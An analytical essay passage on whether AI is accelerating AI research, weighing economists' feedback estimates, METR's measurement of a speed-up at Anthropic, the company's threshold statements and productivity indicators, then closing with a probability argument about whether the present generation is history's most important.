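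The economists measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On this scale, the effect of better algorithms on capabilities is about 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The product exceeds 1 if an extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. The economists estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that this figure has been around 9 percent since the first coding agents appeared, and has been rising.

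At 9 percent, the product is about 0.6. An improvement in AI then leads to a second one 0.6 times as large as the first, which leads to a third 0.36 times as large as the first, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original improvement. AI could therefore more than double the effect of research on progress without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining.

The estimate of 15 percent is very uncertain. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. If so, and research inputs still triple, the first effect becomes ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1, and the required figure drops to about 7 percent, which AI would already exceed. But research inputs may be more than tripling, which would raise the required figure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists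 wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad acceleration. AI might improve very quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, while a shortage of data holds back its progress elsewhere. Research could also stall if there is too little computing power for experiments or too little human judgement. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

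METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct measurement so far. The Indian Express reports that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and that METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3.

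Anthropic had set itself a threshold in advance, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, it alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is slightly below the threshold, but METR's range is wide enough that the true figure could be on either side.

Anthropic's statements reflect the same uncertainty. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which the company says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says this model has probably not met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning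 threshold. These statements can all be true, but if a company can meet a threshold by expecting future progress, the threshold is no longer purely a test of what has happened. A company has good safety reasons to act before crossing it, but the declaration adds little evidence beyond the measurements.

Other curves also fit the data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the company's unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. The next year should help to decide between the two, because a lasting acceleration would bring nearly two years' worth of progress at the old rate instead of one.

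Outsiders can make that comparison only if Anthropic keeps sharing scores for its internal models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He also says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is contributing.

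Other indicators are easier to misread. Anthropic employees who use the company's best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's progress has not sped up nearly that much, so either the employees overestimate the benefit or other parts of the work hold them back. In a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, the median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. This shows that researchers use AI heavily, but not how much faster their research goes.

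Some direct tests have had less impressive results. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR let six AI models try to improve on the record from March 2026, and The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions. The models started from code that people had already optimised heavily, and newer models might do better.

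The evidence for a recent acceleration at Anthropic is fairly strong, and the acceleration has a plausible mechanism. But one year of faster progress is not enough to show that it will last. The case that the acceleration is self-sustaining would be stronger if the measured product of the three effects rose above 1 and capabilities then kept accelerating while computing power and staff grew no faster than before. To show that a wider transition was under way, we would also need to see it in productivity, employment or other figures from outside the AI companies.

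### The record that later generations could break

Good data can show that something is now at a record level, that a trend has changed, or that a transition is under way. It is harder to show that no later time will matter more, because we have no data on later times.

Suppose that historians could measure the importance of every generation since farming began, and that the present one came first out of 333. Suppose also that importance has no trend and that generations are independent, like the years in a village's rainfall record. The chance that the present generation will still hold the record after m more generations is

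333/(333 + m)

| Further generations | Years | Chance that the record survives |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 333 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 33 million | 1 billion | 0.001% |

If importance has been rising, the present generation is less likely to be special, since the next one will probably be more important still. It is more likely to be special if something that happens now, such as the creation of a permanent world government or the extinction of humanity, will limit what later generations can do. Evidence of such a limit would have to come from studying how a world government could last or how likely extinction is, not from a steeper rise in importance up to the present.
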